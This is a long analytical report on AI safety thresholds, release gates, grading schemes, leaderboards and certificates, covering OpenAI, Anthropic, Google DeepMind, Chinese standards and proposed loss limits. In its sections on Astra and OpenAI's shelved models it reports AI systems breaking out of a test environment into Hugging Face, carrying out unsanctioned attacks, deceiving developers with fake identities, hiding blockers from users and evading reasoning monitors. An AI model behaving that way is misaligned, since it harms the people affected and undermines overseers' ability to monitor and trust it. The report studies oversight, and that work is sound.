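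Anthropic moved the other way in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave experience with the old policy as a reason for the change. Models had come close to the old policy's capability levels, and the tests were often too weak to show whether a model had crossed one. Some of the protections required at higher levels also looked out of reach for a company acting alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and an appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors.

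In April 2026, Google DeepMind kept its critical levels and added tracked capability levels in some areas. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this addition and a higher security standard, but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

All three companies now describe dangerous abilities in advance, and none of them publishes a score at which a model automatically passes or fails.

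### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which makes the threshold stricter than its wording, because a model whose abilities are uncertain gets the same treatment as one that has clearly crossed it.

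OpenAI did not reach a firm conclusion until September 1, and it did not rely on benchmark scores alone. It used ExploitBench and a new version written in case the original questions had leaked, and it also had experts direct Astra against real, well-protected software. Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page file. It also found several flaws in an operating system and chained them to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

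Crossing the threshold increased OpenAI's computing needs and delayed training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. It then held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28.

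Even so, the pause was partial and short. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Whether this honoured the 2025 promise to halt development depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. By the time OpenAI said Astra had definitely reached the threshold, it had also decided what the safeguards should be.

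Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted only days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement that its protections were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common standard for checking.

### The model OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, failed at another gate. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two alignment evaluations, which are separate from the High and Critical thresholds. One tested whether it stayed within what a user had authorised, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

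The public explanation compares the model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed number. If the previous model sets the bar, a developer that makes one very safe model will face a harder gate next time, and refrigerator makers seem to have held back improvements for that reason. A relative bar is also too low if the previous model was unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the released model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described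 as real.

OpenAI did not hold back GPT-6.1 Terra, a separate model, which it described in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26. It also said it would keep the shelved model's base, the version before the final stages of training, and build later GPT-6 models on it while working on the failures.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had kept it from completing its task, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex reduce them substantially. According to further findings from the card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*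 (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI rejected one model partly because it reported its actions less truthfully than its predecessor, then seven weeks later released another that did worse than the same predecessor on two similar tests. This could be reasonable, since the released model's lapses may have been smaller, easier to correct with instructions, or outweighed by better behaviour at work. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model met it or OpenAI changed it.

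### The model Anthropic kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

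No published score separated the organisations' version from the public's. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A threshold based on exploiting known flaws and one based on finding new ones might therefore have produced different results. Anthropic could weigh both abilities. It could also consider how many flaws defenders would have time to fix before anyone else had a comparable model, which a pass mark on a hacking test would not reflect.

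### China's numerical pass marks

Chinese rules come closest to the refusal test with which the discussion of pass marks began. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a safety assessment. In February 2024 a standards committee published the criteria in a technical document, TC260-003. These are some of its marks:

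| Check | Smallest sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard developed from this document, took effect in November 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the same 95% refusal threshold the following month in *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

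The second and third marks complement each other, because a model that refused everything would pass one and fail the other. Results still depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Qwen model trained on supportive refusals would have easily passed the 95% mark on SORRY-Bench but fallen far short of it on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

A sample of 300 questions is also small. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% on questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% by luck, and about one in five if it gets a second attempt with new questions. Developers can get second attempts. In July 2024, the Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company whose model had at first failed the regulator's review for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers, guessed, made adjustments and passed months later.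 Kleinberg and Raghavan expect knowledge of a secret test to spread in this way.

Specialised agencies now help AI companies prepare their models for the test, according to the Wall Street Journal. Such help could be investment or gaming, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which. Under the 2024 document, a developer also builds its own bank of test questions for its assessment, so it can easily train its model on questions like those it will use. The regulator's separate review is the only part of the process that resembles a held-out test.

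The marks give little information about the dangers that concern OpenAI or Anthropic, because the list of 31 risks mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A model could pass every check in the table and still be very good at hacking. Still, the Chinese system shows that a regulator can publish numerical marks for a large industry and make a product's launch depend on them.

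### What laws and bills require

American state laws mostly ask developers to write their own gates and publish them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may change their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published frameworks, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

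The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should decide. Developers that sign it agree to define their own measurable risk tiers in advance, state how much risk they will accept, and leave a margin for error. They must also prepare technical documentation for European officials to review, CIO Dive reports. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. It can define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the same model can be subject to two sets of definitions.

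None of these rules requires government approval before a model is released. The MONITOR Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require it for advanced models. Its effect on what developers invest would depend on whether the agency announced its criteria in advance or decided case by case.

### The prize is rarely all or nothing

China's registration requirement fits the theorem's single prize fairly well, but American releases don't.

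Failing a gate usually delays a model's release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flagship model earns money for six months before it is replaced, and that failing delays release by six weeks. The developer would then lose about a quarter of the model's earnings by failing. Because the amount a developer is willing to improve its model grows with the square root of what it stands to gain, it would go only half as far as it would if failure meant no release at all. OpenAI lost roughly six weeks between GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, though that doesn't show how much money it lost. Jackson notes that the decision came a day before the company's developer conference and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

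Restricted releases also let developers earn part of the prize without a full release. OpenAI initially gave access to Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. The theorem requires a restricted release to be worth the same share of a full release to both sides. That is unlikely here, because withholding advanced hacking from most users probably removes a large part of the danger and a much smaller part of the revenue. This trade-off is good for the public, but a developer that already has most of its revenue has less reason to do the difficult safety work that full access would require.

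OpenAI describes a graded rule for its safeguards. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Gates also come earlier than they used to. Astra had to pass a new alignment test before OpenAI's own staff could use it, according to the company's safety overview, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A developer loses less by failing early than by failing just before a launch, so an early gate is easier to enforce but gives a weaker incentive.

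### A developer can't aim at a mark it can't see

The theorem assumes that developers know the pass mark before they invest, which is true in China. Developers at the American companies know the wording of the capability thresholds, but not which combination of test results will convince the people who decide.

For an engineering team, this is close to a random rule. A team that improves a model's honesty by two points raises its chance of approval by an unknown amount. As in the theorem's worked example, the strongest teams have a reason to keep improving, while others may do less. Bunching won't appear in published results, so outsiders lose one of the easier ways to notice that developers are tailoring their work to the test.

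The leaders who make the decision face less uncertainty because they know what they would accept. This matters because they also set the safety team's budget.

### Who holds the developer to its own rule

Any certifier may be tempted to approve a model that scores below the announced pass mark. The temptation is stronger when a developer certifies its own model, because approval also brings in revenue.

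In the worked example, an outside certifier that can't commit gets a value of 0.50 instead of 0.75, because its pass mark is in effect 0. If a company certifies itself, also can't commit, and values the revenue from a release as much as half a unit of safety, the effective mark falls to −0.5. Everyone who can reach that mark stops there, and the value to the public drops to 0.29. The numbers are invented, but the ordering holds whenever a self-certifier gives its own revenue some weight.

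OpenAI's record in 2026 doesn't look that bad. It shelved a finished flagship just before a major event, and it announced that Astra might be Critical when it could have waited for more evidence. Jackson gives the company credit for this but still argues that no private firm should make the decision. His reasons are the money at stake, rivals that may be less careful, and OpenAI's own failures to secure its models and disclose incidents promptly. One costly rejection is fair evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its rule, but it can't show how the company would behave if a competitor were months ahead.

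Developers can also rewrite the rule, which is a separate weakness. On August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the announcement to that statement and to the breach. The revision tightened the company's own obligations by extending monitoring and security requirements to more of the training process. Weakening the gate at that moment would have looked suspicious. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

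Anthropic's change mattered more, because its promise to pause was the closest any of the three companies came to the commitment the theorem requires. Anthropic has also revised its policy often. Its public list of versions, with the changes marked, runs from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. Many of these revisions may be minor, but a safety team planning a year of work can't rely on a threshold that may change in two months.

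Competition makes any unilateral promise harder to keep, and OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this in their policies. If each company may relax its requirements when a rival releases a riskier model, the least careful developer can end up lowering the threshold for everyone. As one response, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. A threshold that applied to all developers would remove this reason to relax requirements, provided that someone other than the developers enforced it.

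Until then, safety commitments have to rely mostly on publicity. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but not quietly. Outside assessors could help in a similar way. In November 2026 OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The intermediary in the theorem does nearly the opposite, keeping its promise by hiding the scores of failed models. An embedded assessor discourages relenting because it can tell people about it, which works only if it can publish findings the company dislikes.

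### Firm thresholds or judgement on all the evidence

The AI Security Institute favours thresholds that evaluators define before they test, and Anthropic built its original policy around them. These thresholds give developers a definite target to invest in, are hard to reinterpret when a launch is due, and let outsiders check whether the company followed them. The critic of OpenAI's 2025 framework wanted the company to fix more in advance. Part of that complaint proved right the following year, when OpenAI had to work out its response to a Critical model after it already had one.

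Google DeepMind's holistic assessments and Anthropic's risk reports take the opposite approach, judging the evidence as a whole instead of applying a fixed threshold. So does OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day that the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI describes them as a goal and admits that AI is still far from that rigour. Judgement has advantages when tests leak and when models may recognise them. A company that looked at all the evidence could set aside a perfect ExploitBench score it didn't trust and watch the model attack a browser instead, while a company with a fixed threshold would have had to decide what to do about the score.

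People can judge wrongly, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke out had no monitor running on it because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since replaced that judgement with a rule requiring monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

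## Published grades, leaderboards and product certificates for AI

Several organisations publish results about AI models and companies but have no power to stop a release. Developers have a reason to respond only if customers, staff or lawmakers care about the results. Leaderboards provide the clearest evidence of how developers respond, although they rank models by ability or popularity, not safety. There is much less evidence about safety grades and certificates.

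### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, a test of how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes over 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Developers can practise on 12,000 of them, and MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 private for the official test. A group of specialised AI models then classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

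The share of unsafe answers determines the grade. Most grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, this consists of the safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives the boundaries that MLCommons uses, and the last column supposes that the reference system answers 2% of prompts unsafely:

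| Grade | Unsafe answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Over 6% |

Each grade covers a wide range of scores, so a developer can often improve its chatbot without earning a better grade. A chatbot whose share of unsafe answers falls from 2.9% to 1.1% stays at Good. A chatbot at 0.9% is graded Very Good, and its developer would have to eliminate eight-ninths of the remaining unsafe answers to reach Excellent. A developer that cares only about the grade would therefore stop improving its chatbot once it had just qualified for one, as it would under a pass-fail rule.

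Wide grades help keep the private prompts useful, because a developer that retests its chatbot after every change learns less about those prompts from a grade of "Good" than from a rate of 1.8%.

The practice prompts could also help MLCommons detect gaming. If it published each version's rates on the practice and private prompts next to the grade, buyers could see how much of an improvement carried over to the private set.

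MLCommons grades chatbots on each category of hazard and overall. If each category has about 1,000 private prompts, a chatbot with a true rate of 1.3% unsafe answers has about a one in six chance of scoring below 1% and earning an undeserved Very Good. Over all 12,000 prompts, this would almost never happen. MLCommons also lists the automatic evaluator as a source of uncertainty. If the evaluator wrongly flagged two in every thousand safe answers, even a perfectly safe chatbot would miss Excellent.

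MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later round, added attempts to trick the chatbots. Three systems earned Very Good for safety without the tricks. No system earned Excellent in this round or in version 1.0. MLCommons didn't name the systems, so a developer could learn from its own result, but buyers couldn't use the grades to choose between systems. The round therefore provides very little evidence about how developers respond to public grades.

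The grade counts only unsafe answers, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would get Excellent. The Chinese standard closes this loophole by limiting refusals of harmless questions. AILuminate's first version also excluded hazards that appear only in longer conversations. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium is now working on tests of agents and of models that handle images.

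### Report cards for companies

Other graders look at what a company does and promises. The best known is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using published documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Each company's final grade is the average of the experts' grades. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

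Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall alone would have moved Meta up one place, so a change in rank is poor evidence that a company changed anything, including in response to an earlier grade.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, proposed a way to grade the documents in which companies set out their safety gates. The rubric has seven criteria, such as whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it and whether it allows for mistakes. Graders mark the framework from A to F on each criterion, using 21 more specific indicators. They could do this through a survey, workshops in which experts compare reasons and revise their marks, or an audit with access to confidential information.

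The rubric treats all seven criteria as equally important, which is one of its listed limitations. If a grader averaged the grades, a framework with six As and an F for whether it would keep risks acceptable would get about a B. A minimum standard on that criterion would prevent this.

Alaga and colleagues hoped that grades would start a "race to the top". In December 2025, the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies in much more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The "best of all companies" column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any rival on every criterion:

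| Part of the framework | Median company | Best of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Companies scored poorly even on some basic practices. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept.

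A company could raise its score a great deal within a few weeks by copying its rivals' wording. That would be investment rather than gaming only if the company kept its new promises, which the scoring can't measure. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess written commitments, and that companies' practices may differ from them.

The law may also discourage companies from making the specific promises that earn better scores. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a court can more easily recognise a breach of a specific promise than of a vague one. A few extra points in an outside ranking give a company little reason to write down a promise it doubts it can keep.

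### Did any grade change what a company does?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company changing a safety practice because of one of these grades, though companies may well have done so without announcing it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and both matter to AI developers. But nobody seems to have separated the effect of a grade from the effects of the new laws, new staff and more dangerous models that arrived in the same two years.

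One episode suggests that the effect is weak, at least for developers that already rank first. Two months after its framework came first in SaferAI's scoring, Anthropic replaced it with one that dropped the promise to pause. The experts for the summer index considered evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they could take this change into account. Anthropic still came first overall and in five of six areas, partly because its framework was comparatively well established. The experts may have thought the new version was just as good. Still, a ranking gives the leader little reason to avoid weakening its framework if it expects to stay first.

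SaferAI found that other companies had also weakened commitments in earlier revisions, sometimes without explaining why. To test whether its grades influence companies, a grader could add new criteria without announcing them. If companies then improved more on the published criteria than on the secret ones, the grades probably caused some of the improvement.

### How developers climb a leaderboard

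The evidence is much better for the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. A model that refuses a dangerous request probably loses the vote to one that answers it well, so a high rank is not evidence of safety and could be slight evidence against it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

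Meta also entered a special version that it had tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The public could download a different version, which later came 32nd. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. A safety certifier would face the same problem if it tested a special version. It could avoid this by downloading or buying the product as a customer would.

A developer can also rise without touching its model at all. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tried several methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In their simulations they could:

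- vote against a model's rivals, even when the model itself wasn't in the comparison, which raised some models by up to 20 places;
- enter copies of a third model that usually lost to the favoured model but beat its rivals, which raised one model from 19th to 4th;
- ask questions that suited the favoured model, such as prompts in Hungarian, which raised one from 33rd to 18th.

Combining the second and third methods raised one model by 45 places. The largest gains from votes or prompts took up to 10,000 extra votes, a tenth of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the votes already on the leaderboard, so Arena's main text ranking, with over five million votes, would take about fifty times as many. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons, so their results show only what a dishonest developer could do. The Llama 4 case is a real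 example, though the developer there stayed within loose rules.

One attempted repair to the ranking, giving more weight to wins by strong models, cut the largest gain from entering copies of a model from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average possible gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. None of the three methods works on tests with fixed private prompts, such as AILuminate's, because outsiders neither vote nor choose the questions.

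Developers seem to work on the areas where they trail rivals. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 on Arena, which gives separate scores for areas such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each extra ten points by which a developer had trailed the best rival in an area, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points there on average. A developer that trailed by 40 points in coding and 10 in mathematics would therefore gain about 14 points more in coding than in mathematics. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

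Chance could produce some of this pattern, since a model with an unluckily low score in one area will tend to score higher next time, but Raman and colleagues found that noise alone did not explain it. They don't claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement, which could have other explanations. Copying a known method is easier than inventing one, and a developer whose customers complained about its model's coding would have worked on coding anyway.

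This pattern is the reverse of what happened in Chicago schools, where teachers gave up on the pupils furthest from the pass mark. One would expect it if every gain is rewarded. A safety leaderboard with a separate score for each kind of harm might lead a developer to work on the harms where it is furthest behind. Nobody has shown this for safety, and the votes don't show whether a model has become better at coding or has learned to write the sort of code voters like.

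Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Each point gained now moves a model up more places, which strengthens the incentive to improve but also the incentive to cheat. Fleisig and colleagues found that votes raised a model's rank most when several other models had scores just above its own.

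### Certificates that companies buy

Businesses that buy AI products often want a certificate as a simple assurance they can show to their own customers or lawyers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. Auditors check, for example, whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own work. They don't test whether its model refuses harmful requests. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025.

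This certificate resembles the one in Camboni and Carnehl's model that requires work but guarantees nothing about the result. It may still be useful, since a company that never assesses its risks is unlikely to reduce them. But two certified companies could sell models that differ greatly in safety.

AIUC-1, launched in 2025 for AI agents, also tests the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents. An auditor checks the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful content, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months. The frequent tests are probably the most valuable part, because an agent can change a lot between annual audits.

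To buyers, both certificates are pass-fail. A company that does badly at first can usually fix the problems and continue, and few would announce a failed attempt, so buyers can't tell a company that passed easily from one that needed many attempts. Insurance could restore some of the reward for improving after passing, if the insurer sees the detailed results and charges less to cover safer agents.

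The company that wants the certificate chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. A strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied the same arrangement among factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

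The Gujarat factories did not need to game a test, because their auditors falsely reported many results just inside the limit. An insurer that must pay when a certified agent causes harm has more reason to want honest tests than an auditor who only collects a fee. No experiment like the one in Gujarat exists for AI certificates, and there is little public evidence on whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

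### Could a capability score carry a legal limit?

In late 2026 the two leading American developers began to discuss a numerical limit that might apply to both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss means a more capable model. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

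Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which has produced large gains in ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

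| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. A limit at a capability score of 140 would have done the opposite.

The other two drawbacks are ways developers could respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, at almost no cost. It could also move its spending to reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this shift could make models more likely to act against people's intentions, and reports evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on one stage of training might therefore make models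 more dangerous.

Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set time after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI.

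*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a loss limit. A model's loss becomes infinite if it assigns zero probability to a word or letter that then appears. A model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and perhaps retraining the model to bring out its hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues also want an outside body to settle disputes about what counts as gaming. They still favour a loss limit because a flawed standard could be improved.

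Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so a single limit can't apply to both companies' current figures. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a common data set. Choosing the limit would be harder, since no particular loss marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Mistakes also matter more now that loss is falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were set 0.05 below the best current model's loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

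Developers would also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could save these up and advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Refrigerator makers may have held back improvements for a related reason, but in AI the delayed improvements could arrive all at once.

Lawmakers already use a continuous measure, the number of operations used in training, as a rough stand-in for capability. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A company with one model above the threshold must still publish a safety framework, but the law's requirement to report on each new frontier model may not cover its models below the threshold. A capability score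 would probably keep up with such changes better than a count of operations, but it would be much easier to lower on purpose.

A score seems better suited to triggering outside tests than to banning a model. The developer would then lose less by crossing the threshold, so it would have less reason to make its model look weak. A regulator could also set limits on several measures and require tests for any model that crossed one of them. With limits at a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 140, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 would all have required testing, and a developer trying to avoid the tests would have had to stay within both limits.
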